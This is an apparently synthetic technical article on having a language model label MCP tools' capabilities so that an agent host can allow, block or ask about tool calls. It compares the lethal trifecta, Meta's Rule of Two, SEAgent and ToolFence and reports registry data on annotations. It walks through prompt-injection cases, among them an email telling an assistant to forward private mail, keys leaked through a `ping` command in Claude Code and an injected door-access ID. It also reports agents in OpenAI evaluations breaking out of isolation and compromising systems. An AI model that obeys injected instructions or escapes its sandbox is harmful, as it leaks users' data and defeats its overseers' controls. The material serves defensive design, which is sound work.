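# Labelling AI agents' tools with a language model: how reliable the labels are and how permissions can rest on them

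## Why an agent's permissions depend on knowing what its tools do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. Tools are functions, such as one that reads a mailbox or posts a message. The model picks a tool, a program runs it, the result is added to the text the model is working from (its context), and the model picks the next step. Without tools, a model can only advise. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes users who open the calendar and send the email themselves, as the model suggests. With tools, the model takes those steps itself, so the choice of tools determines what the agent can do. For example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code tool with the right access tokens (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*).

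The application that runs the agent, called the host, decides whether each tool call goes ahead. To decide without asking a person every time, the host needs to know whether each tool can read private data, bring in text from strangers, send data out, or change or delete things. A capability label records such a fact as a value from a fixed list. A policy is a rule that uses these labels to determine whether the host allows a tool call, blocks it or asks a person. Some developers now have a language model assign the labels, and any mistake it makes about a tool carries over into the permissions.

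### Where tool definitions come from

A host usually learns about a tool from the tool definition its publisher supplies, which consists of a name, a description and a parameter schema (the list of inputs and their types). The common standard for sharing these definitions is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP, a publisher writes a server, a small program that offers one or more tools. Despite the name, a server is usually a program that people install on their own computers (Willison, 2025, *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*).

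The host requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns their definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required text input called `location`. When the model reads this definition and selects the tool, the host sends the server a call with the name and input filled in. The definition has no field for the code that will run. Publishers also choose the tool names, which need only be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a `search` tool that does something different.

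Many of these publishers are strangers to the people who use their tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing the July version of the standard, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Only 8,469 of the tools came from the official servers of registered companies such as PayPal or GitHub. Those servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads that Stein could trace, so people use known publishers more than the number of tools suggests. But the supply is growing quickly, and the share of new servers that show signs of being built with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Users also can't assume that a registry has vetted the servers it lists. The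 security firm Trail of Bits, in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), found no standard process for registries to review code.

### Prompt injection, and why combinations matter

Even a well-made tool from an honest publisher can bring in hostile text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions that someone places in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. It can work because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably identify whose instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore send an assistant an email asking it to forward its owner's password reset messages.

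Attempts to prevent prompt injection by training or filtering have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second*, as reported by Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, tested 12 published defences with automated attacks that could adapt to each defence over many tries. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero success for attackers against most of them. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants beat all 12.

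Researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities go further in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade defences inside the model, so they want designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and have a separate mechanism check every request against a policy. The conjecture may be too strong, but the case for an outside check requires only that nobody can guarantee the model's behaviour today. An outside check also applies to harmful actions that no attacker prompted. The paper cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

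What should the policy forbid? Blocking every tool that touches private data or outside text would leave little for an agent to do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, locates the danger in a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data off.

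The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Without untrusted content the attacker cannot reach the model, without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without an outward channel the data cannot leave. Sometimes a single server supplies all three. GitHub's own MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

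Users often assemble an agent's tools from several publishers, none of whom can see the whole set. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a March post on tool labels, therefore treats risk as a property of the session (one continuous run of the agent) and notes that a tool like `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

Security engineers describe an attack as pairing a source with a sink, and lecture slides from UT Austin apply these older terms to agents. For labelling tools, a source is a tool whose output brings private data or untrusted text into the agent's context. A sink is a tool through which data can leave or the agent can take a consequential action.

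That last clause, about consequential action, goes beyond the trifecta, which deals only with stolen data. Injected text can also make an agent delete files or change someone's access rights, which can do harm even if no data leaks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases. It lists three properties: [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state (alter anything outside the conversation) or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

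Willison welcomed the wider third property, but in a passage he soon added to *New prompt injection papers*, he objects that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even when the agent holds no private data. He seems right, and Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege (giving a component only the permissions its task requires). The two rules also classify some tools differently. A tool that deletes email is harmless under the trifecta but a sink under the Rule of Two, so a developer who may want to switch between the rules should record "sends data out" and "changes things" as separate labels.

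### A small agent with three tools

Suppose an assistant has a mail reader, a web search and a mail sender. The mail reader gets two labels, private data and untrusted text, because anyone can write to a mailbox. The web search gets untrusted text. The mail sender is a sink. (Assume that the search tool passes its queries to one search company and nowhere else. A tool that could open any web address would be a sink too, since the address itself can carry stolen data.)

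Once a session has taken in both private data and untrusted text, the host must ask the user before any call to a sink.

| The user's request | Tools called, in order | In the context before the last call | Host's decision on the last call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message the user has dictated | mail sender | nothing from tools | allow |
| Summarise the unread mail | mail reader | nothing from tools | allow |
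| Check a claim in an email | mail reader, web search | private data, untrusted text | allow |
| Find a train time and mail it to a colleague | web search, mail sender | untrusted text | allow |
| Answer the unread mail | mail reader, mail sender | private data, untrusted text | ask |

A spam message in the inbox might instruct the assistant to collect the user's private mail and forward it to a stranger, which is the attack Meta describes for its hypothetical Email-Bot. The model reads the message through the mail-reading tool, follows the instruction and requests the mail-sending tool. Before any data is sent, the host pauses and shows the user the outgoing message, with an address the user has never seen.

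Applied bluntly, the Rule of Two would rule out this agent from the start, because its three tools together cover A, B and C. Tracking which properties the agent uses during a session is more precise, and Meta allows for this. An agent may move from one permitted pair of properties to another as long as it never completes the chain from untrusted input through private data to action. Meta also lists ways to break the chain without prompting the user each time, such as letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders or send it only to trusted recipients.

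The table also shows the policy's drawbacks. The user probably wanted the assistant for answering mail, and that is the only job that now needs approval. The train-time request goes through without approval, although by Willison's objection a hostile web page could make the assistant send something abusive in the user's name. A stricter policy would require approval for that request too.

The host's decisions depend on the labels being correct. If the mail reader carried only the label for private data, the host would count no untrusted text in the last row and would allow the mail to be forwarded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar failure in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds.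 An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address it pinged. Looking up that address was enough to send the keys to the attacker's server.

### Who assigns the labels

A tool's publisher can label it, for example by declaring in its definition that it only reads data. MCP calls such declarations annotations and requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

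A tool's label can also come from fixed rules on names, such as treating names that begin with "get" as reading and those that begin with "delete" as destructive. These rules take almost no computation and give the same answer every time. But tool names follow no common pattern. The Model Context Protocol specification lists `getUser`, `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list` as valid names, and another of its example tools, `execute_sql`, could read a database or erase it depending on the query. In one demonstration by Willison, a tool named `add` adds two numbers and also posts one of its inputs to an outside website.

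A person can label each tool by reading its definition, and its code where that is available. A language model can do the same, using written criteria for each label.

People turn to a language model when they have many tools to label. Kellogg (2025), in *MCP Colors*, put about 200 tools in a spreadsheet and had a language model sort them into his colour-coded scheme, which left him free to work on the wording of the criteria. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label all 177,436 tools, and 14 experts each labelled 100 by hand as a check. At one minute a tool, a person would need a little over three hours to label Kellogg's list and about 74 working weeks of 40 hours to label Stein's.

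A company with a few hundred tools could still label them all by hand once. It would then have to label new tools as servers add them, recheck tools when publishers rewrite their definitions, and start again whenever the developer changes the criteria. Kellogg values the written criteria because they carry over to tools he has not seen yet.

Labels save work in another way, whether a person or a model writes them. Kellogg notes that the number of tool combinations a security tester would have to try grows far faster than the number of tools. Two hundred tools make about 1.3 million sets of three. With labels, the labeller judges the 200 tools one at a time, and the policy handles the combinations.

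### Labelling a tool and judging a call

The host checks the policy at every call, but a tool's capabilities can be determined either once, in advance, or each time the agent asks to use it. These are different tasks with different weaknesses.

If tools are labelled in advance, the labels are set before the agent has read anything hostile, and people can inspect and correct them. But whoever assigns a label sees only the tool, not the inputs it will be given. The same tool can send mail to the user's own address or to a stranger, and `execute_sql` can run a harmless query or a destructive one. A cautious label therefore has to describe the worst the tool could do with any input, so the policy will sometimes block harmless calls.

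Judging each call separately allows its inputs to be considered. If a person does the judging, the interruptions add up. Model Context Protocol (2025) told hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that developers of autonomous agents treat such confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment) instead. People also approve prompts they do not understand. If a second language model does the judging, it adds time and expense to each call, and if it reads the session to understand the call, it may also read the attacker's text.

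There is a serious argument that labels fixed in advance cannot be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can state the permissions beforehand, whereas an agent's job arrives in ordinary language and changes as the work goes on. The paper calls for permissions that follow the task. Fixed labels can still serve such a policy, since the host can combine them with the session's history and with simple checks on the inputs, such as a list of approved recipients. According to Model Context Protocol, the group working on MCP's annotations lists as an open question whether labels should be able to change between calls, and is considering a draft proposal to add a check just before a tool runs.

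## Defining the labels and instructing the model

If two tools have identical labels, the host's label-based rules treat them alike, whatever the tools do. A developer should therefore start from the policy and choose the labels that the host needs to apply it. Each additional label is another question the model can get wrong, and a label that no rule uses has no benefit.

### Colours and roles

Kellogg's scheme has two labels. A red tool brings in untrusted content, and a blue tool can take a critical action. A tool may be neither. No agent may combine red with blue. The scheme has no colour for private data, one of Willison's three capabilities, because Kellogg's agents always handle it.

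His red examples include a Google search and a tool that searches a database of medical billing codes taken from the internet. His blue examples are deleting an email, changing a user's permissions and sending an email to the chief executive. The last example shows why he prefers "critical action" to "communicates externally" or "changes state". The chief executive is allowed to see the information, so nothing leaks, and sending an email hardly changes any state, but the wrong email could badly embarrass the sender. Labelling a tool blue therefore requires a judgement about consequences, and a developer who uses a model to label tools has to put that judgement into words.

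Data inputs get colours too, so an agent that starts with a PDF from a prospective customer is red before it has called any tool. Kellogg suggests storing each tool's colour in an MCP metadata field, which makes it possible to check for unsafe combinations before or while the agent runs.

Suppose the host checks colours during the session for the mail assistant described earlier. The mail reader and the web search are red, and the mail sender is blue. The host lets the assistant send a message that the user has dictated, but doesn't let it answer the unread mail, or look up a train time and mail it to a colleague. The earlier policy allowed the train request because it blocked sending only when the context held both private data and untrusted text. Two colours cannot express that policy, but their stricter rule prevents the abusive email that a hostile web page might prompt.

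A colleague of Kellogg's suggested grading each colour from 1 to 5 and setting thresholds, so that users could take more risk without anyone relabelling the tools. Grades would also allow partial trust, since a reviewed document might drop from red 4 to red 2 instead of losing its colour altogether. Kellogg compares removing a colour to a website's checks on a form, and he thinks most people would accept a text that ten people had reviewed. He leaves open whether one person, or a language model, would be enough. However, it is much harder to write criteria that separate a 3 from a 4 than to ask whether a stranger could have written some of a tool's output, which two labellers can usually agree on.

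*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into three roles. In an email client, reading contacts or drafts is trusted retrieval, reading emails or attachments is untrusted retrieval, and sending or deleting email is an action. These roles suit the paper's defence, which examines each action for signs that the user did not authorise it and so does not need a privacy label. But a tool that both changes things and returns text from outside fits none of the roles, because a retrieval tool by definition modifies nothing and the defence assumes that an attacker's text can arrive only through untrusted retrieval.

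### SEAgent's five attributes

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a much larger label set in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Their system, SEAgent, records how information passes between tools and agents and blocks a call if the path leading to it matches a forbidden pattern. Each tool has exactly one value for each of five attributes.

| Attribute | Values | Meaning |
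|---|---|---|
| Object | local, external, physical | The tool works on the local machine, on an outside service, or on a device such as a door lock |
| Action | read, write, execute | It retrieves information, modifies or deletes something, or does something observable such as sending a message or making a payment |
| Sensitivity | low, moderate, high | It poses negligible risk, may affect the user's status or the system without direct harm, or may cause irreversible harm, financial loss or danger |
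| Privacy | general, personal | Whether its output contains sensitive personal information |
| Integrity | trusted, unfiltered | Whether someone has filtered or verified its output, or the output is raw and may contain injected instructions |

The sensitivity levels are adapted from FIPS 199, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Privacy is based on Bell-LaPadula, a classic security model for preventing leaks of secret data, and integrity is based on Biba, a classic model for keeping out unreliable data.

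The first three attributes describe what the tool does and the last two describe what it returns, so a rule can treat the same tool as a source, a sink or both. SEAgent's main rule against prompt injection denies a call if output from an external, unfiltered tool has reached the agent and the call would write or execute at moderate or high sensitivity. This resembles Kellogg's rule, with an added exemption for minor actions.

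The values allow 108 combinations, but none of them records whether a tool can send data out. Ji and colleagues had people label the tools in InjecAgent, a collection of test attacks on agents. `GmailSendEmail` and `SlackLeaveChannel` got the same five labels: external, execute, moderate, general and trusted. A rule against data theft has to block outgoing mail after the agent has read something private, but one based on these labels would also stop the agent from leaving a Slack channel.

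SEAgent's rule against data theft therefore refers to the mail tool by name, denying any path to `send_email` from a tool with personal output and high sensitivity. A server that calls the same function `GmailSendEmail` needs a separate line, and so does every other tool that can send data out, of which InjecAgent has several. The human annotators gave identical labels to tools for sharing a saved password, sharing genetic data and switching off two-factor authentication, although only the first two send the user's data to anyone. One more yes-or-no attribute, "can send data out", would separate those two from the third and let a single rule cover every tool that has it.

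SEAgent also distinguishes write from execute, but its published rules never use the distinction, because the only rule that mentions a sink's action accepts either value. The two values are hard to tell apart, and the published labels are inconsistent. Deleting a code repository counts as write in one benchmark, while deleting an email counts as execute in another. For `SlackLeaveChannel`, the model's label was write and the human label was execute. Merging the two values would remove such disagreements without changing any decision under those rules.

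### Labels on data, and room for doubt

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose that MCP replace its optional annotations with required labels. They expect servers, rather than a model, to supply the labels, but the set is useful either way. It covers at least a tool's capabilities (read-only, write-only, read-write, execute and so on), the confidentiality of its data and the trust level of its output. Developers can add further keys.

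In one of their examples, the host blocks any flow of data tagged `private` to a tool with the capability `external_write`. This achieves what SEAgent's theft rule does without listing mail tools by name. `external_write` still needs a careful definition, because leaving a Slack channel also writes to an external service. The written criterion has to be whether a call can carry information from the agent's context to someone outside.

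Another key, `is_PII`, records whether data contains personally identifying information. Its value can be yes, no or unsure, and "unsure" can trigger a request for the user's confirmation. SEAgent's attributes have no "unsure" value, so a labeller in doubt must guess, and anyone reading the table later cannot tell the guesses from the well-founded labels.

Doshi and colleagues also label single pieces of data, such as the title of a calendar event. They describe an agent that lists events, moves them and emails the people affected. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues, even though no attacker is involved. If a single label marks everything the tool `list_events` returns as private, the host can prevent the leak only by blocking every email after the agent has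 looked at the calendar, so the agent could not notify anyone. Doshi and colleagues instead want each email to leave out whatever its recipient should not see. For that, the host needs labels on the events themselves and a record of who attends each one.

### Labels on parameters

Ji and colleagues leave a tool's inputs out of its labels because attackers may manipulate them. One of their own case studies shows the drawback. They attacked CaMeL, a defence in which a model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added text with a different ID to that message. The agent called the right tools in the right order, but it used the wrong ID and granted access to the attacker.

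A rule based only on tool labels can stop this attack by refusing every grant of access after the agent has read a message, including the grant the owner wanted. SEAgent's rules can also test inputs, for example by checking whether an email address belongs to an approved domain. That works for a known list of recipients, but not for a daughter whose ID is new to the host.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) flags parameters that are "authority-sensitive", such as the recipient and the amount in `send_money`. The agent may fill unflagged parameters freely, but a flagged value must come from the user's request, a trusted record or a source that the plan for this task specifies, such as a bill that the user asked the agent to pay. This partly answers the objection from Ji and colleagues, because the host checks where a value came from and does not need to recognise a bad one. The homeowner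 might still be at risk, since the attacker's ID and the daughter's appear in the same message.

Attacks that change only an input are common enough to matter. Li and colleagues sorted the 629 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use working tools. In 85 pairs, about one in seven, the attack needed only tools that the user's task already required, and it changed an input such as a recipient or a file path. These attacks would leave nothing unusual in the list of tools called. Another 524 attacks needed at least one additional tool, and 20 fitted neither group. Flags require more labelling, and with four parameters per tool, Kellogg's 200 tools would need 800 further judgements.

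### The labelling instructions

Ji and colleagues publish the full prompt for their labelling model. They used OpenAI's o1 and had people check the results. The model receives one tool at a time, as a structured record of its name, summary, parameters, return values and possible errors. It must return a value for each of the five attributes, followed by an explanation. The prompt's criteria add several instructions to the short definitions in the table above:

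1. For the object, "local" applies only if the tool makes no requests to external networks.
2. For the action, fetching information from the web counts as reading, and sending email counts as executing.
3. For sensitivity, "high" also covers reading, downloading or editing the user's private data. Sending email is the example of "moderate".
4. For privacy, the model must consider only what the tool returns, whatever data the tool works on.
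5. For integrity, "trusted" applies only if a trusted third party has verified the output or if the output is highly predictable. Anything published through public channels is "unfiltered".

The privacy instruction prevents the model from treating a mail sender as a source just because private text passes through it. It may also explain why the published labels give `GmailSendEmail` general, trusted output but give AgentDojo's mail sender personal, unfiltered output. Both labels could be right if `GmailSendEmail` returns a short confirmation and AgentDojo's tool returns a copy of the message. A labeller would need a description of each tool's return value to know.

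The sensitivity criterion is weaker. It defines a moderate tool as one that does not directly leak private data and gives sending email as the example, although email is the channel the theft rule has to block. A model that follows the criterion will therefore not flag sending email as dangerous. The "high" label covers any tool that reads private data, so a mail search gets the same label as a bank transfer. A developer who forbids highly sensitive operations in order to stop payments will also stop the agent from reading mail.

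A worked example in a prompt can also conflict with the written criteria. SEAgent's prompt gives two examples, a tool that turns on a camera and a tool called `read_a_note`. It labels the note reader as having low sensitivity and general output, although a personal note may well hold private information. The example did little harm for at least one similar tool, since the model labelled a search of Evernote notes as having high sensitivity and personal output.

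The prompt calls the fifth attribute `integrality`, but the rule language's grammar calls it `integrity`. Anyone who reuses both should use one spelling, because a rule that checks a missing attribute may never match, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches.

The excerpt that Li and colleagues print from their tool classifier's instructions consists largely of prohibitions. The model must not infer risk from fragments of tool or parameter names, and must consider the descriptions and parameter schemas as a whole. Willison's `add` tool, which also posted one of its inputs to a website, shows why a name is poor evidence. A model may still rely on names despite the instruction. A developer can test for this by renaming some tools, labelling them again and checking whether the labels change.

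Other rules address the risks of labelling many tools in one request. The model must classify every tool exactly once, copy each name exactly, invent no tools or parameters, and never identify a tool by its position in the list. If a model skips the 14th of 50 tools and a program matches the answers by position, each later tool's label goes to the tool before it. SEAgent avoids this by sending one tool per request, but has to repeat the criteria each time. ToolFence's classifier must also leave the choice of tools for a user's task to a separate step, so that the labels do not depend on the task.

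ToolFence's effect labels include read, local computation, communication, financial, external write and delete. Because communication is a separate label, the tool that sends mail and the tool that leaves a Slack channel can be labelled differently. ToolFence does not need a label for untrusted output, because it treats every tool's output as data that cannot authorise anything. The host stores the finished labels separately from the third-party tool descriptions, which may influence which tool the agent proposes to call but cannot change the permissions.

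*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a fuller record of each tool. An entry lists the tool's parameters, return values and side effects (what the tool reads or changes without showing it in the output). Each item gets a data type, a role, and levels of confidentiality and integrity. A small graph records which inputs affect which results. The paper's example is `git_clone`, which downloads a code repository. The tool uses an address supplied by the agent and creates a new folder on the computer, but the agent sees only a message that the download has finished.

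Labelling only the return value would miss the danger here. The returned message is predictable, so it would count as trusted under SEAgent's criteria. But the downloaded files may contain an attacker's instructions, which reach the agent later through an ordinary file reader. If the record includes the side effect, the host can mark the folder as untrusted and apply that mark to anything read from it. When data from several sources are combined, AgentArmor keeps the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. This requires ordered levels, which is another reason to use grades if a developer can define them well.

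AgentArmor handles risk with rules attached to particular tools. In the paper's walk-through, the rule for a payment tool forbids a call if the integrity of any parameter is medium or lower and the agent's role is limited to email. That rule would not suit an agent that pays invoices, so a developer with several agents should store such rules separately from the facts about the tool. The harder problem is that a tool definition may omit side effects and the flow of data inside the tool, and Wang and colleagues assume that tools behave as specified.

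### Four tools labelled by hand

Labelling a few awkward tools by hand can expose gaps in the criteria before a model applies them to hundreds. Take these four:

- `search_mail` finds messages in the user's mailbox.
- `fetch_url` downloads any web page.
- `run_shell` runs any command on the user's computer.
- `post_update` sends a text to one chat channel, which the developer chose when installing the tool.

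The labels describe each tool's worst case.

| | `search_mail` | `fetch_url` | `run_shell` | `post_update` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads private data | yes | unknown | yes | no |
| Brings in untrusted text | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sends data out | no | yes | yes | unknown |
| Takes consequential actions | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Parameters to check | none | `url` | `command` | `text` |

The mail search tool is the easiest to label. Like the mail reader, it is a source of both private and untrusted data, so the form must allow more than one label. SEAgent handles this well because it treats privacy and integrity as separate attributes, and both the people and the model labelled the output of `GmailSearchEmails` as personal and unfiltered. "Sends data out" is "no", assuming the search query goes only to the mail provider, which already holds the mailbox.

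The URL fetcher brings in whatever the page contains. It also sends out whatever the agent puts into the address, much as the `ping` command did in the attack on Claude Code. Opening a link can also confirm a subscription or approve a request. A labeller who thinks of fetching as reading will miss these effects, and SEAgent's prompt encourages that mistake by listing the fetching of web information under "read". The model accordingly labelled a similar tool, `WebBrowserNavigateTo`, as read with low sensitivity, whereas people labelled it as execute with moderate sensitivity. Ji and colleagues justify the higher sensitivity by the risk of phishing. A better criterion would be whether anyone outside could observe any part of the input.

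For the fetcher, a label on the parameter lets the host allow an address that the user typed and ask about one that the agent assembled after reading private mail. Without that label, the policy would have to treat every fetch as a possible leak, and an agent that has read mail could no longer look anything up on the web.

Whether a tool that fetches web pages can read private data depends on where it runs. On a public server it reads public pages, but inside a company's network, or in a browser with the user's logins, it can open internal documents. The tool's definition may not specify where it runs, in which case the correct label is "unknown".

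The shell can do everything in the table. Under Kellogg's scheme, the shell and the fetcher are each both red and blue, so a spreadsheet column that accepts only "red", "blue" or "neither" has no correct value for either. Two columns would allow correct labels, but his rule would then ban both tools from every agent. ToolFence gives each tool a single effect label, which is too few for a shell. A flag on the shell's parameter helps little, because one string contains the program to run, the files to read and the destination.

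SEAgent's labels for `TerminalExecute` show how a single choice between "local" and "external" can mislead. Both the people and the model chose "local". The main rule counts only external tools as sources of injected text, so it would not count the shell, even though a shell can download a web page. For privacy, the people labelled the output "general" and the model labelled it "personal". The model seems right, since a shell can print any file the user can open.

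A developer can change the shell's labels by changing the environment it runs in. In a sealed environment with no network connection and no user files, the shell cannot read private data or send anything out. The labels therefore apply to the tool as installed, and the labelling model needs a description of the installation. The developer could also replace the shell with several narrow tools, each of which would be easier to label.

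`post_update` resembles a mail sender, but an attacker cannot choose the recipient. The tool can leak private data if a supplier's staff also read the channel, but not if the user is the only reader. The name and the parameter schema may be the same in both cases, so again the labeller must be able to answer "unknown". SEAgent's criteria would probably give this tool the same labels as `GmailSendEmail` in either case. "Takes consequential actions" is "yes" because a false or abusive message can do harm even when every reader is entitled to the information, as in Kellogg's example of the chief executive. The text is worth checking for the same reason, though where it came from matters more than where it is sent.

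An "unknown" value needs its own instructions, because a model that may answer "unknown" without giving a reason could do so for every difficult tool, and the user would have to confirm every call to those tools. The criteria can require the model to name the missing fact that would settle the label. For the fetcher, that fact is whether it runs with the user's logins or inside the company's network, and for the channel, it is who can read the messages. The developer can usually look up such facts once and replace the "unknown" before the agent runs. Until then, the host can treat the answer as "yes", or ask the user, as Doshi and colleagues suggest for data tagged "unsure".

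## What the model sees: descriptions, declared annotations, code and behaviour

How often a labelling model has to answer "unknown" depends on the evidence the developer gives it. The publisher's annotations and the tool's description are the easiest to get, because they come with the tool definition. A program can read the annotations without a model, but a model has to interpret the description. Source code takes more effort, because someone must obtain it and work out which parts belong to which tool. A test run usually takes the most effort, since it needs an isolated environment, usable inputs and a monitor.

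A hypothetical tool, `get_report`, has the description "Returns a customer's sales report for a given month" and two inputs, `customer` and `month`. It runs on a company's own computer and fetches the report from the company's database. After each call, it also sends a copy of the query, but not the report, to an analytics service outside the company to give its publisher usage statistics. The tool still needs the label "sends data out", because an injected instruction could make the agent put a stolen password in the `customer` field, and the password would leave with the query.

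### MCP's four hints

MCP has offered annotations since its March 2025 revision. Besides a display title, it defines four, each either true or false. Their definitions in the table come from Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, and the examples of host behaviour come from Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post.

| Hint | Meaning of "true" | Value to assume if missing | What a host might do if true |
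|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads and changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, and does more than add things | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted text |

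`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter mainly for tools that change something. A tool that deletes files, for example, can be both destructive and idempotent, since deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once.

Hosts must not trust annotations from untrusted servers. According to Model Context Protocol, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers therefore asked during the review of the annotations how a host could use them. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted hosts to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The final standard calls all annotations hints and lets each host decide how much weight to give them.

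Hints from an unknown publisher add almost nothing for a host that follows the defaults, because the reassuring values may be false and the host would assume the alarming ones anyway. The hints are slightly more useful to a labelling model. A publisher has little reason to declare a harmless tool destructive, so an explicit `destructiveHint: true` is better evidence that a tool is destructive than a missing value.

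Even accurate hints also fit permission labels poorly. None of them records whether a tool reads private data. A tool that sends mail is a sink, but its publisher can correctly declare it non-destructive because it only adds a message. `openWorldHint` covers both text coming in and data going out. A host can tell a web search from a mail sender by also checking `readOnlyHint`, but a tool that fetches any web address, which is also a sink, may have the same hints as the search. According to Model Context Protocol, even "external" could mean either anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine.

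The publisher of `get_report` could make it look harmless without lying. By the strict definition, its `readOnlyHint` should be false, because a read-only tool creates no data "in any system" and the analytics service stores a new record, but a publisher thinking only of the sales database would set it to true. `openWorldHint` could reasonably be false, since the tool contacts only a closed, known set of services, namely one database and one analytics service. A host that trusted this publisher might then run the tool without asking anyone.

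Asking publishers more specific questions would help. In March 2026 five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. One, on trust and sensitivity, came from GitHub and OpenAI, which had run into gaps while using MCP in production. Model Context Protocol also quotes a newsletter reader's suggestion of three fields, `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`, which correspond to Willison's three capabilities. A publisher who has to fill in `can_exfiltrate` for `get_report` is more likely to remember the analytics call.

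WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools to visiting agents, has a hint for untrusted text called `untrustedContentHint`. Search Engine Journal quotes Chrome's advice that developers consider adding it to any tool that returns user-generated content or data from outside sources. A shop's product-review tool, for example, may read only the shop's own database, so its publisher could call its domain closed, even though strangers wrote every review. The hint records who could have written the text, which is information a policy against prompt injection needs. But a tool without the hint may still return untrusted text. WebMCP was still in a public trial when the article appeared, and according to the article, web and marketing staff, rather than security staff, will probably add most of the tools.

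### How publishers fill in the hints

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the hints that publishers declare. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers, and asked each of the 9,234 with a remote address for its tools. Of these, 4,838 returned a total of 98,291 tools, and most of the rest failed to connect.

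The census leaves out servers that people can only install as packages, because listing their tools would have meant running them. Trofimov and Novikov also did not call any of the tools, so their figures reflect what publishers declare, whether or not it is true.

One publisher, Pipeworx, distorts the totals. It supplied 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%, and set all four hints on every one of them.

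| Share of tools | All publishers | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive, where the hint applies | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Trofimov and Novikov give a separate rate for only one of the four annotations, `destructiveHint`. Publishers set it on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools that they also declare read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools have a value that applies, and about three quarters of those values are "not destructive". Publishers therefore declare that some 3,000 tools, out of more than 98,000, can destroy something. Pipeworx makes little difference to these two figures.

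Many of the values probably come from a template. A single combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) covers 39.9% of the tools, but only 7.3% once the publisher Pipeworx is left out. Of the servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination, but on the median server that sets any hints, the most common combination still covers 79.4% of the tools. A developer who wants to use annotations as evidence should first check whether a server gives every tool the same values, because identical values probably reflect no judgement about any particular tool.

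### How often descriptions match the code

Labelling models usually rely on a tool's description, and SEAgent's received no code. A description can include information that the hints leave out, such as whose data the tool reads, but it can also be missing or wrong.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, the most common language for MCP servers. They found that 2,170 of the tools (11.3%) had no description. The cause may often be a skipped comment, because MCP's Python kit can use the comment at the top of a function as the tool's description.

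For the other 17,030 tools, the researchers built a detector called DCIChecker, which works in four steps:

1. A program finds each tool in the source code and extracts its name, input schema and description.
2. The program gathers the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, along with the project's own functions that it calls, down to three levels. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests.
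3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the description with the code twice. One prompt asks whether they are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent.
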